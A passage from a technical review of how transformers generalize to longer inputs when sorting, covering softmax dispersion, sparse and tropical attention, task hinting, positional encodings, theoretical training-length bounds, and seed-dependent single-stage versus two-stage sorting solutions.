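Mohsenvand then built a network that compares the priorities directly. For each item, it counts the others with a higher priority, then picks the item with the lowest count. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. A version trained with a soft count instead of an exact one fell to 42% at 4,096 items. The same weights at zero temperature were right on at least 99.96%, so the comparisons were correct and the softening caused the errors. As with the Neural Execution Engine, the design supplies part of the answer, because the network receives the result of each comparison between two priorities instead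 of learning to compare them.

### Alternatives to softmax

Veličković and colleagues suggest several other ways to avoid dispersion. One is to drop the rule that weights must sum to one, as linear attention does, though this makes it harder to rank items. *SEMA* (2025), however, points to image tasks on which linear attention focuses less well than softmax. It also argues that differential attention, which subtracts one set of softmax weights from another, still disperses.

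Sharper attention is not always better, because some tasks need attention on every item, whereas finding a minimum needs it on only one. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on one such task, deciding whether every number in a sequence was positive. The networks could handle sequences much longer than those in training, but they failed when one number was unusually large. In one example, the number 70 took nearly all the attention weight, and the network ignored the other numbers, some of which were negative. Several sparse and rescaled versions of softmax gave no consistent improvement.

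*Tropical Attention*, by Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It scores a query q against a key k by subtracting the largest difference between their corresponding entries from the smallest. If q is (3, 1, 2) and k is (1, 1, 1), the differences are 2, 0 and 1, so the score is −2. It then adds each item's score to that item's value and keeps the largest total. Extra items cannot dilute a maximum, though one of them can still wrongly produce the largest total.

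Hashemi and colleagues trained one-layer networks on inputs of length 8 and tested most of them at length 64. One task was to mark every copy of the k-th smallest number in an unsorted list, as the Quickselect algorithm does. The F1 score, which is high only if the network marks most of the right positions and few wrong ones, was 3% with softmax, 17% with adaptive temperature and 68% with Tropical Attention. The longer lists also required the network to mark more positions than in training, because the numbers ran from 1 to 10 and a list of 64 contains each value about six times. When Hashemi and colleagues kept the length at 8 and used numbers from 11 to 21, Tropical Attention scored 44% and the other two scored zero. They also warn that Tropical Attention may need more time and memory than softmax.

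A more direct test on sorting comes from Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. They replace softmax with entmax, which sets a threshold for each list and gives every item below it a weight of exactly zero:

αᵢ = max(0, (a − 1)·zᵢ − τ)^(1/(a − 1))

Here zᵢ is the logit, a controls how sparse the weights are, and the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. At their setting of a = 1.5, an item whose logit is at least 2 higher than all the others gets all the weight, however many items there are. The 5.69 lead from the Gemma example would therefore be enough for a list of any length. In their adaptive version, each attention head also learns to rescale its logits as the input grows.

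The authors trained two-layer transformers to sort sequences of length 64 and measured exact match on longer ones:

| Attention | Length 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax with logits scaled by length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 32 items only | 100% | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Entmax | 100% | 99.3% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Adaptive entmax | 100% | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |

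Changing only the attention function raised the list length at which the networks collapsed from below 128 to beyond 256, which is good evidence that softmax was limiting them. Scaling the logits, which is meant to counter dispersion, did not help. Exact zeros in the attention weights may matter more for sorting than a sharp peak.

Adaptive entmax must have made more errors per item at length 512 than at length 256. At the same error rate, doubling the number of items would have lowered its exact match from 79.7% to about 64% (0.797 squared), but the measured figure was zero. The positional signal may be part of the cause. In half of the heads, an item's logit falls with its distance from the query, and entmax gives no weight to an item that is far enough away. The other heads have no such limit, so the positional signal cannot be the whole explanation.

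## Sorting learned from lists of up to twenty numbers

Yan's group taught a transformer the steps of selection sort one by one. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, gave ordinary transformers only unsorted lists of at most 20 numbers and their sorted versions, then tested them on lists of up to 100. Their results are now dated, but they tried more remedies on one sorting task than most later studies have.

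The numbers are integers from 1 to 100, drawn at random with replacement. To imitate text on the internet, where short examples dominate, 80% of the training lists have two to five numbers and the other 20% have six to 20. The average training list has between five and six numbers. The network reads the list and a separator, then outputs the sorted list one number at a time. It has no positional encoding because fixed and learned encodings gave similar or worse results.

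### More data and more layers

All the networks learned to sort lists of the training lengths perfectly. For a two-layer network, increasing the number of training lists from 1 million to 160 million raised exact-match accuracy at length 50 from 64% to nearly 90%. Going from two layers to four also helped at that length, but eight and twelve layers gave no further improvement. At length 100, every network's exact-match accuracy was below 1%.

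All-or-nothing scoring alone cannot explain this drop. If errors are independent, 90% exact match at length 50 means an error rate of about 0.2% per number, which would give 81% exact match at length 100. A result below 1% needs an error rate of at least 4.5% per number, more than twenty times higher.

Awasthi and Gupta also report the edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct list. If the correct answer is 3, 7, 7, 9, 12 and the network outputs 3, 7, 9, 12, the edit distance is only 1, although exact match is zero and only the first two numbers have the right rank. The ordinary network also got much worse on this more lenient measure as lists grew.

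### Repeated values

One statistic that changes with length is the number of repeats. The chance that a particular integer is missing from a list of n draws is 0.99ⁿ, so the list contains on average 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) different values. Similar calculations give the number of values that occur several times:

| Average per list | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 4.9 | 18.2 | 39.5 | 63.4 |
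| Values occurring at least twice | 0.1 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 |
| Values occurring at least three times | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

Because most training lists are very short, about 85% of them have no repeats, and fewer than 1% contain any value three times. A list of 100 contains about eight such values. A network that always outputs the smallest number larger than its previous output can sort any list without repeats, but it drops the extra copies of repeated numbers. To get repeats right, it must also track how many copies it has output. A network that could handle two copies but not three would still sort 99% of the training lists.

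Longer lists contain more repeats, and their distinct values lie closer together, about 5 apart in a list of 20 and 1.6 in a list of 100.

### Task hinting

The paper's main remedy is task hinting, which means training the network on a simpler related task alongside sorting. In the successor task, the network is given a list and one number from it, and must output the number that comes next in sorted order. For the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the number 4, the answer is 5. Training steps alternate between the two tasks, which share the whole network except the output layer. The successor examples are no longer than the sorting examples.

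In a second experiment, a tenth of the training lists contained many repeats. To make a list of 20, for example, the authors picked ten different integers and drew all 20 numbers from those. Such a list has about nine different values, each occurring 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times in an ordinary list of 100. Exact match at length 100, with 160 million training examples, was as follows:

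| | Ordinary lists | One list in ten with many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | below 1% | close to 0% |
| Sorting and successor task | 52.4% | 92.6% |

Extra repeats did not help the network trained only on sorting, so a lack of repeats cannot be the only reason it failed. They did help the network with the successor task, which suggests that repeats mattered once a larger problem was solved. The hinted network was also steadier on test lists in which every value occurred two, three, four or five times.

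Comparing the network's internal vectors with the vectors it uses to represent each number helps explain why the successor task helps. After the first attention layer, the vector at the separator points most strongly to the smallest number in the list. After the second, the vector at each output number points to that number and its successor. With the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the vector at the output 43 points to 43 and 78, and the last layer then removes the 43. So even without hints, the network finds the minimum and then one successor after another. Hinted networks carried out both operations more accurately on longer lists.

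Other hints were much less useful. Training the network to complete a row of copies of the same number helped slightly. Training it to pick the rarer of two numbers, each repeated several times, made it sort worse than with no hint, although handling repeats seems to require counting. Training on all three hints together gave mixed or negative results.

The benefit also depends on the main task. For networks trained to add 1 to numbers of up to ten digits, using the carries as a hint raised exact match from 41% to 47.7% at 15 digits and from 0.3% to 0.5% at 20 digits. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) describes a later variant that trains the auxiliary task on longer inputs than the main task, and the network can then do the main task on longer inputs too.

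### Scaling attention with the length of the list

Awasthi and Gupta also constructed, by hand, weights for a two-layer transformer that sorts lists with repeats. In its second layer, one attention head finds the next larger value. The other compares the copies of the current number before the separator with those after it. Suppose that the input has c copies and the output so far has j. The head counts each input copy as +1 and each output copy as −1, and because attention takes an average, the result is

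(c − j) / (c + j)

If this signal is positive, the network still has to output another copy. If it is zero, the network moves on to the next larger value. When one copy is missing, the signal is 1/3 for a number that occurs twice and 1/9 for one that occurs five times, so numbers that repeat more often leave less room for error.

The construction needs sharp attention on lists of any length, so it multiplies the logits by β·ln n, where n is the length of the list. If a competing item's logit is δ below the best one before scaling, its weight relative to the best match is exp(−βδ·ln n) = n^(−βδ). Together, n such competitors have a relative weight of n^(1−βδ), which shrinks as the list grows if βδ is above 1. With a fixed multiplier, their combined relative weight would grow in proportion to n, an effect called attention dispersion.

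The authors then built this scaling into trained networks, with a learnable β in each attention layer. These are the exact match scores, all with 160 million ordinary training examples:

| | Length 50 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 89% | 0.0% |
| Sorting only, scaled attention | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| With successor task | 99.2% | 52.4% |
| With successor task, scaled attention | 99.7% | 64.8% |

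Scaling raised accuracy at length 100 from 0% to 42% for a network trained on only 1 million lists. Using 160 times as much data had not achieved this, which is good evidence that the standard softmax was part of the problem. However, Vasylenko and colleagues got no benefit from length-dependent scaling when they went from lists of 64 to 128. Their networks used a positional signal and trained on much longer lists, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

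### The RASP-L conjecture

For a transformer trained to near-perfect performance, the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues sets three conditions for success on longer inputs:

1. A single transformer can represent the correct method for every input length.
2. The method is simple, meaning that a short RASP-L program can express it.
3. The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that is right on them but wrong on longer inputs.

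RASP-L programs have no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Repetition comes from running the program again for each output. The programs can move one place forwards or backwards, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

The sorting program returns the smallest number larger than the latest one, in a single attention step.

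This program drops repeated values, so Zhou's group drew its lists without replacement. The most direct way to handle repeats is to count the copies before and after the separator and compare the counts, but RASP-L cannot compare two separate counts. A longer program can avoid this by averaging +100s and −100s, much as in Awasthi and Gupta's construction. Repeats therefore make sorting harder by the conjecture's measure. The group saw a similar effect in copying, where networks trained on lists of up to 40 symbols were perfect at length 50 when all the symbols in a list were different, but failed when there were only two symbols, which had to repeat.

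Zhou's group trained sorting networks on lengths spread evenly from 1 to a maximum, which had to be at least 35 for the networks to do well at length 50. Awasthi and Gupta trained networks of the same size on lengths up to 20 and reached nearly 90% accuracy at length 50, even though repeated numbers made their task harder. Positional encoding may explain part of the difference, since Zhou's group used learned positions and Awasthi and Gupta used none.

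The third condition explains why the mix of training lengths matters. Zhou's group trained networks to count from one number to another, such as from 2 to 5, rather than to sort. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not work on longer ones at all. Such a network can learn to stop after a fixed number of outputs instead of at the right number. Even with mixed lengths, failures on long sequences often came from networks stopping too early. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers or more counted almost perfectly up to length 150.

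The conjecture does not specify how much longer the inputs can get before performance drops. The third condition is also hard to check in advance, because finding the shortest program that fits a data set is probably intractable.

### Positional encodings

Huang, Yang and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), attribute an apparent contradiction in the literature to untrained positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), found that transformers without positional encoding did better on longer inputs than those with the usual encodings. But the absolute encodings in that study were trained only on the first positions. Huang's group finds that absolute encodings do better than none when training covers all positions.

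A transformer without positional encoding still has some information about order, because each item can only attend to earlier ones. It can, for example, compute 1/t at position t, but neighboring values quickly become hard to tell apart. The values at positions 20 and 21 differ by 0.0024, and those at positions 100 and 101 by only 0.0001. This makes it hard to copy a list with repeats, which requires exact positions. Sorting does not require them, which fits Awasthi and Gupta's finding that positional encodings did not help. In preliminary sorting experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues found that positional encodings made networks learn more complicated methods.

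Zhou's group spread short examples over a long input window. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss and colleagues instead assign each training input a random, increasing set of positions from a longer range. A list of five might get positions 2, 5, 11, 12 and 18. The tasks in their study include bucket sort. The range must be longer than the longest test input, but if it is far too long, training covers too few of its positions.

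Some relative encodings subtract from the logit a penalty that grows with the distance between two items, and others learn a bonus or penalty for each distance. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) studied addition, where the network must find matching digits. They trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. With a learned relative encoding called FIRE and randomised positions, the best of ten runs was right on more than 98% of sums of 100 digits, though other runs were much worse. Randomised positions helped FIRE but hurt KerpleLog, another relative encoding. All encodings failed without labels that marked which digits belonged together.

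In 2023 experiments by Zhou's group, rotary encoding did worse than learned positions on counting, addition and two other tasks, but the group did not test it on sorting. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with nine encodings on inputs of up to 32 items, tested them on up to 256, and found that different tasks need different encodings. Absolute sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up an item by its position, and relative encodings worked for finding what had followed an earlier copy of the current item. Only networks without any encoding learned to match brackets nested to any depth, and they did so in only one of five runs at one size. Altabaa and colleagues did not test sorting.

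### How long the training lists must be

Theorists have recently studied how long training inputs must be to rule out every method that handles them correctly but fails on longer ones.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study this question for C-RASP, a language related to RASP-L whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. They prove that for programs with only two layers of counting, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Their proof uses the fact that a C-RASP program can check whether the symbol counts in a string solve a given system of equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x·y = z. If a sufficient length were computable, one could determine whether the system has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm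 can do this for all such systems.

The theorem concerns the worst program of a given size, so sorting could still need only short lists. The same group did find a bound for transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision, as on real computers. Training inputs of length exponential in the program's size are always enough, and some programs require them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the required length from exponential to polynomial by measuring strings in compressed form, but the number of training examples can still be exponential.

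Earlier experiments suggested that the length of training examples can matter more than how many there are. Yang and colleagues note that networks with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Networks trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and past a certain point more training data made little difference.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, put length and quantity into one formula. It applies to fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding and to random strings from an alphabet of s symbols. For N training strings of length up to K, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

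ρB / (N·a(K))

where ρ = s/(s − 1) and B grows with the size of the networks. The term a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with a chance of 1/s. C is a length by which any difference between the learned and the correct method must be able to show up. With two symbols and C = 10, a(K) is 0.001 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length of the strings therefore does as much for the guarantee as 600 times as many strings. Below K = 10, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee at all.

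In experiments on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, longer training strings did greatly reduce the number of strings needed. Tasks that required larger networks also needed more and longer strings, but the size of the network being trained mattered little. The formula cannot yet give a training length for a real network, because its constants are far too large at normal precision.

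The repeats in Awasthi and Gupta's lists show why longer lists can be so valuable. On average, a list of 20 contains 0.11 triples (sets of three equal numbers), and a list of 40 contains 0.99. One list of 40 therefore contains, on average, more than four times as many triples as two lists of 20, for the same number of training tokens. A mix in which 80% of the lists have at most five numbers contains almost none.

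## Two sorting methods learned from the same training data

Two networks may differ only on inputs that are rare in short lists, so the difference can go unnoticed until the lists get longer. The two-layer transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues are an unusually clean example because they all trained on identical data. Only their random starting weights, which depend on a number called the seed, can explain why some of them sorted longer lists and others did not.

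Each list contains 16 different integers between 1 and N, where N is 128, 256 or 512 in most of the experiments. Each layer has one attention head, followed by a feedforward network that processes each position separately. The networks have no positional encoding. Training ran for 60,000 steps of 4,096 new lists, about 246 million lists, and continued long after the networks had reached 100% accuracy.

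### Removing the second attention layer

To find out what each network had learned, the group deleted only the attention in layer 2 and tested the network again. The results fell into two tight clusters, with some networks still sorting whole lists correctly and the others getting almost none right. Deleting the attention in layer 1 made every network fail.

Some of the networks need their second attention layer (two-stage solutions) and others do not (single-stage solutions). Two-stage networks sort longer lists almost without error, even lists that contain every integer from 1 to N, while single-stage networks fail on long lists. These tests count the individual outputs that are correct, so the difference does not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

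One attention layer is enough to sort a list without repeats. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, describe how a one-layer network does it, following an analysis that McDougall made in 2023. The network puts most of its attention on the smallest number in the list that is larger than its latest output, and less on the numbers larger than that, then copies what it attends to. Suppose the list is 42, 7, 19, 88, 23 and the latest output is 19. The weights might be 90% on 23, 9% on 42 and 1% on 88, so the network outputs 23. Qi and Zhong found the same method in a bootcamp project that year, using a network with only about 15,000 parameters.

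The single-stage networks work in much the same way, but their attention is less precise. Sometimes the wrong number gets the most attention weight, yet the output is still right. Gatmiry's group suspects that attention only selects a few candidates, and that the feedforward layers then pick the right one from their blend.

### Why long lists are crowded

The group attributes the failure of single-stage networks to the value gap, the difference between neighbours in sorted order. A short counting argument gives the share of neighbours that differ by exactly 1. Henze used the same argument to study lottery draws in *The Distribution of Spaces on Lottery Tickets* (1995).

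Draw K different numbers at random from 1 to N, sort them, and choose any two neighbours. Now take all the lists in which these two are at least 2 apart. In each one, subtract 1 from the larger neighbour and from every number above it. The numbers are still all different and in order, but they now lie between 1 and N − 1. Adding the 1 back reverses the step, so there are exactly as many of these lists as there are ways to choose K numbers out of N − 1. Writing C(N, K) for the number of ways to choose K numbers out of N,

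P(gap ≥ 2) = C(N − 1, K) / C(N, K) = (N − K) / N

P(gap = 1) = K / N

There are 10 possible lists of three numbers out of five. The first gap is at least 2 in four of them (1-3-4, 1-3-5, 1-4-5 and 2-4-5) and 1 in the other six, or 3/5 of the lists.

The same trick works for runs of consecutive integers. The chance that a number and the next three in sorted order are all consecutive is K(K − 1)(K − 2) / (N(N − 1)(N − 2)). For numbers from 1 to 256, this gives:

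| Length of list K | Average gap | Neighbours that differ by 1 | Four in a row consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers has 15 pairs of neighbours, so on average about one pair differs by 1. A network that sorts these lists perfectly must therefore be able to order an isolated pair of close numbers. But the lists rarely contain clusters of close numbers, so a network that cannot sort clusters incurs almost no extra loss in training.

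Crowding is a problem for a single attention layer at any list length. Without positional encoding, the score that layer 1 gives a candidate depends only on the candidate and the latest output, not on how many other numbers are in the list. Suppose the list is the integers from 101 to 116 in mixed order and the latest output is 101. The right answer is 102, but 103, 104 and 105 get similar scores, so the attention output blends several nearly identical numbers. In an ordinary training list, the number closest to the right answer would usually be much further from it.

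Single-stage networks fail on lists of consecutive integers, even lists of only 16 numbers, while two-stage networks sort them. The networks almost certainly never saw such a list in training, because a random list of 16 numbers out of 256 is fully consecutive about once in 4 × 10²² lists. Training lists were the same length, so this is strong evidence that a change in the data is enough to make single-stage networks fail. The result also connects two things Yan's group noticed separately in 2020, that transformers confuse close numbers and that their attention blurs on long lists.

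Longer training lists help single-stage networks. After training on lists of 32 numbers, they get 89% of the outputs right on a fully consecutive list, and after training on lists of 64 they get all of them right. But large gaps are rarer in longer lists. In lists of 16 numbers drawn from 256, about 6% of gaps are larger than 40, while in lists of 64 only about three in a million are. In tests on lists with one large empty interval, every network handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it. That size was smaller for networks trained on longer lists. Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

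### How the two layers divide the work

In two-stage networks, layer 1 tends to handle small gaps and layer 2 larger ones. As the gap to the next number grows, layer 1 attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already in the output, none of which can be the answer. Deleting the attention in layer 2 reduces whole-list accuracy to zero, but most two-stage networks still correctly output every number that is only 1 higher than the previous one, which also suggests that layer 1 handles small gaps.

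The division is only a tendency, since a minority of two-stage networks lose accuracy even at a gap of 1. In a further analysis without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 also depended on the number itself, and was close to chance for small numbers and nearly perfect from about 250 upwards. At a gap of 10 it levelled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero for all numbers.

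Deleting a layer only shows that the network needs it, so the group also redirected each layer's attention, in interventions it called hijacks. In one, it forced layer 1 to attend to a chosen number, but let the change affect only the signal that bypasses layer 2's attention. In the other, it forced layer 2 to attend to the chosen number. A hijack succeeds if the network outputs that number instead of the correct one. The test used 23 two-stage networks, lists of 32 numbers and N = 512.

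At a gap of 1, both interventions could change the answer, though the success rates varied widely between networks. On about 20% of inputs, either one was enough on its own. By a gap of 10, redirecting layer 1 worked much less often, and by a gap of 20 it hardly ever worked, while redirecting layer 2 still worked nearly every time. This is better evidence for the division of labour than the attention patterns alone, because it shows which layer controls the output.

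### An upper bound passed between layers

At average gaps, layer 2 attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time and layer 1 only about 86%. Gatmiry's group proposes that layer 1 helps layer 2 by giving it an upper bound, in the following way:

1. From the latest output z, layer 1 attends to a larger number x in the list, which may or may not be the next one.
2. The feedforward network in layer 1 combines z and x into a new representation at that position.
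3. Layer 2 computes its query from this representation, and the query gives high scores to numbers between z and x.
4. Layer 2 attends most to the smallest number in that window.

If the latest output is 250 and layer 1 attends to 270, layer 2 only has to order the numbers from 251 to 270, rather than every number up to 512. The group calls this windowed monotonicity, because the scores need to fall steadily only within the window. Layer 2's scores are visibly smoother inside their windows than layer 1's, which are noisy across the whole range.

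To test the proposal, the group fixed the latest output at 250 and forced layer 1 to attend to different values of x. Layer 2's highest-scoring number rose with x and rarely exceeded it. It levelled off at about 300 once x was far above 250, perhaps because such distant hints almost never occur in training. When layer 1 split its attention equally between two, three or four numbers, layer 2 mostly followed the smallest, as sorting requires.

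In most of the two-stage networks the group examined, layer 2's attention depended almost entirely on the output of layer 1's feedforward network. Withholding all other inputs from layer 2's attention lowered accuracy by at most 0.05%. Two networks trained with N = 1,024 were exceptions.

The pattern does not hold when x is very close to z, as is usual in very long lists. The upper bound can therefore help explain success at medium lengths, but in the most crowded lists the networks must rely more on layer 1's ability to handle small gaps. The paper presents the upper bound as a hypothesis and does not show that removing it makes a network fail on longer lists.

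A rough measure of how precise the attention is is how many numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention weight. At the training length, this count averages about 1.5 in both layers of a two-stage network and 3.6 in layer 1 of a single-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the layer 1 average rises to 3.1 in the two-stage network and 8.7 in the single-stage network. The two-stage network's layer 2 average grows faster, reaching about 6 at 16 times the training length. This measure would miss attention spread thinly over a whole list, because at most 24 numbers can each receive more than 4%.

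Veličković's group had already shown that attention must eventually spread out as items are added, and the paper suggests that the upper bound is one way for a network to counteract this, by reducing the number of items that compete strongly for attention.

### Choosing the method through the starting weights

The group could choose which solution a network learned by changing the standard deviation of its initial random weights. The standard deviation is normally 0.01 in both layers, and with N = 128, 26 out of 100 such networks became two-stage. When it was 0.013 in layer 2, all of them did. When it was 0.012 in layer 1 and 0.01 in layer 2, none became two-stage.

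A plausible reason is that larger starting weights in a layer produce larger gradients at first, so the layer learns sooner. If layer 1 learns to sort lists of 16 on its own, little error remains for layer 2 to learn from. The attention patterns fit this account, since layer 2 in single-stage networks almost never attends to the number that the network outputs. However, some networks whose layer 2 started with larger weights relied on that layer too heavily, divided the work between layers less clearly and did worse on long lists.

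Scaling both layers together gave much less control. Very small starting weights gave about as many two-stage networks as single-stage ones, and very large weights gave nearly all single-stage ones. In between, the outcome changed unpredictably from one scale to the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that, when a task requires combining simple operations in new ways, the overall scale of the starting weights decides whether a transformer learns the operations or memorises their results. Neither sorting solution is memorisation in this sense, because both sort new lists of 16 perfectly.

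Whether a network is single-stage or two-stage also depends on the range of numbers, N, and the network's width. With N = 64 nearly all networks are single-stage, and with N = 512 most are two-stage. Wider networks are less likely to be two-stage. At N = 256, every network that represents each item with 32 values is two-stage, and none with 80 values is. The group interprets this to mean that networks use layer 2 when the task is hard for their size. A wider network can more easily tell close numbers apart, so it sorts with one layer and then fails on longer lists.

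### More heads, more layers and longer training lists

Single-stage networks no longer fail on long lists when each layer has two attention heads. With 64 values per item, all the two-head networks were single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists. One-layer networks also sorted long lists with two heads, but not with one. A network therefore does not need two stages to sort long lists, and single-stage networks fail only when one head must do all the sorting.

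Gatmiry and colleagues did not analyse how the two heads divide the task, though removing either one breaks the network. Urdshals and Urdshals studied this division in their one-layer networks, trained on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Often each head handled different ranges of numbers. In other networks both heads covered the whole range, with one copying the number it attended to and the other slightly suppressing it. It is unclear whether either arrangement explains why Gatmiry's two-head networks sort long lists.

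The gaps in the training data influenced which arrangement appeared. For a given average gap, the heads tended to divide the range when the gaps varied a lot, and one head tended to do nearly all the sorting when they varied little. When the heads did divide the range, smaller gaps led to smaller regions, which allow the attention scores to fall more steeply from one number to the next. The steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant even when the average gap changed more than tenfold. Training seems to steepen the scores only until they separate typical neighbours. This independently supports the idea that networks learn to handle the gaps they see. Networks trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2 also did considerably worse on ordinary lists, where the average gap was 4.7.

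The group also trained 50 four-layer networks, again with one head per layer. Each network needed two, three or all four of its layers. When layers 2 to 4 started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 networks used only layer 1, and only those 14 failed on longer lists. The deeper networks did not show the clean division by gap size, and the number of candidates did not shrink from layer to layer.

Even a two-stage solution does not guarantee success when the training lists are very short. Every two-stage network trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sorted lists of 256 essentially perfectly. Results varied among those trained on shorter lists, and none was perfect. Among two-stage networks trained on lists of four, those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list at gaps of 1 did better on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77.

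### The reversal on finding a minimum

Finding the smallest number in a list is the first step of sorting it, but on this task the single-stage networks do better than the two-stage ones on longer lists. The group trained the same two-layer architecture on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, drawn with replacement. They used a larger range than for sorting because finding the minimum is easier, and few networks became two-stage with smaller ranges.

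Both kinds of network are accurate at the training length. Two-stage networks make more mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum. Single-stage networks handle those inputs better but do worse with some kinds of repeated numbers.

The authors offer a possible reason why repeats are hard. Suppose that the minimum occurs once and has an attention score of a₁, while n copies of the second-smallest number each have a score of a₂. Because softmax uses the exponential of each score, the minimum outweighs all the copies together only if

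exp(a₁) > n · exp(a₂), which means a₁ − a₂ > log n

With natural logarithms, the lead must exceed 0.7 for two copies, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. An extra layer may help a network achieve that lead.

Crowding increases much more than repetition as lists get longer. In a list of 16 numbers up to 4,096, neighbouring values are about 240 apart on average. In a list of 1,024 they are about 4 apart, but a number that occurs at all still occurs only 1.13 times on average. Two-stage networks handle crowding badly in this task, so the second layer hurts their performance on longer lists. The same layer helps in sorting, where they handle crowding well. The group has not worked out why the two tasks differ.

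In a third task, the network receives eight different coin values and a target, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 20 and a target of 37, for example, the remainders are 17, 5 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the networks did not split cleanly into two groups, and the link between method and performance was weaker than in sorting.

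### Other tasks and larger networks

The sorting task had no repeated numbers. Adding them would have required changing the experiment, because a single attention layer without positional encoding cannot keep track of how many copies it has output. Qi and Zhong found that repeats were much harder even for one-layer networks with positional information. The network they trained on lists without repeats sorted every such list, but another, trained on lists with repeats, sorted only 96.8% of the difficult ones. The second network seemed to be mixing two methods, finding the next larger number and computing directly which number belongs at each rank. When they prevented its attention from using the previous output, which rules out finding the next larger number, the network sorted every test list. They suspected that it had started with the method that was easier to learn and had never fully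 abandoned it.

Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so Zhou and colleagues' conjecture suggests that transformers should succeed on longer lists, but it does not predict that success depends on the random seed. The seed also matters in arithmetic. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the accuracies formed one high cluster and one low cluster. The clusters stayed separate when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single output token. In a smaller addition experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 15 networks, combining three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. The networks performed very differently, and the group thought that both the weights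 and the data order were probably responsible.

Zhao's larger networks succeeded more often, but Gatmiry's wider ones failed more often, possibly because the tasks differ. Zhao's group found that one-layer networks were perfect at the training lengths but never solved longer sums, however wide they were. For sorting lists of 16, one layer is enough, and extra width makes a one-layer solution easier to reach.

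Gatmiry's networks are tiny, and the paper leaves open whether the random seed also determines which method larger models learn from natural data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained with ten seeds at each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all of those with 160 million or more parameters did. The ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in training for each seed, as particular attention heads learned the patterns they needed. Copying the attention patterns of a few heads into the last saved version of the model that had failed recovered most of the missing performance. These results show that the seed affects whether and when a language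 model acquires an ability, but they don't establish whether models that all have the ability use different methods.

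## Graph networks trained to execute textbook sorting algorithms

Gatmiry's networks were trained only on lists and their sorted versions, and the method they learned depended on their starting weights. Another approach is to choose the method in advance and train a network to reproduce its steps, as Yan's group did for selection sort. This line of research takes its name from *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), which points out that a neural network, unlike a sorting algorithm, is not guaranteed to sort lists of every size. In an early example from *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020), a network given the comparison of every pair of items learned to sort by choosing two items to swap at each step. It sorted lists of the training length but failed on longer and shorter ones.

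The standard test in the field is CLRS-30, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. (Veličković is also the first author of the proof about softmax.) It covers thirty algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give the benchmark its name. Four of them sort:

- Insertion sort puts each item in turn into its place among the items already sorted.
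- Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- Heapsort arranges the items in a tree with the largest at the top and repeatedly removes it.
- Quicksort splits the list into smaller and larger items and sorts each part.

Networks train on lists of at most 16 numbers, and the test uses lists of 64.

### How a list becomes a graph

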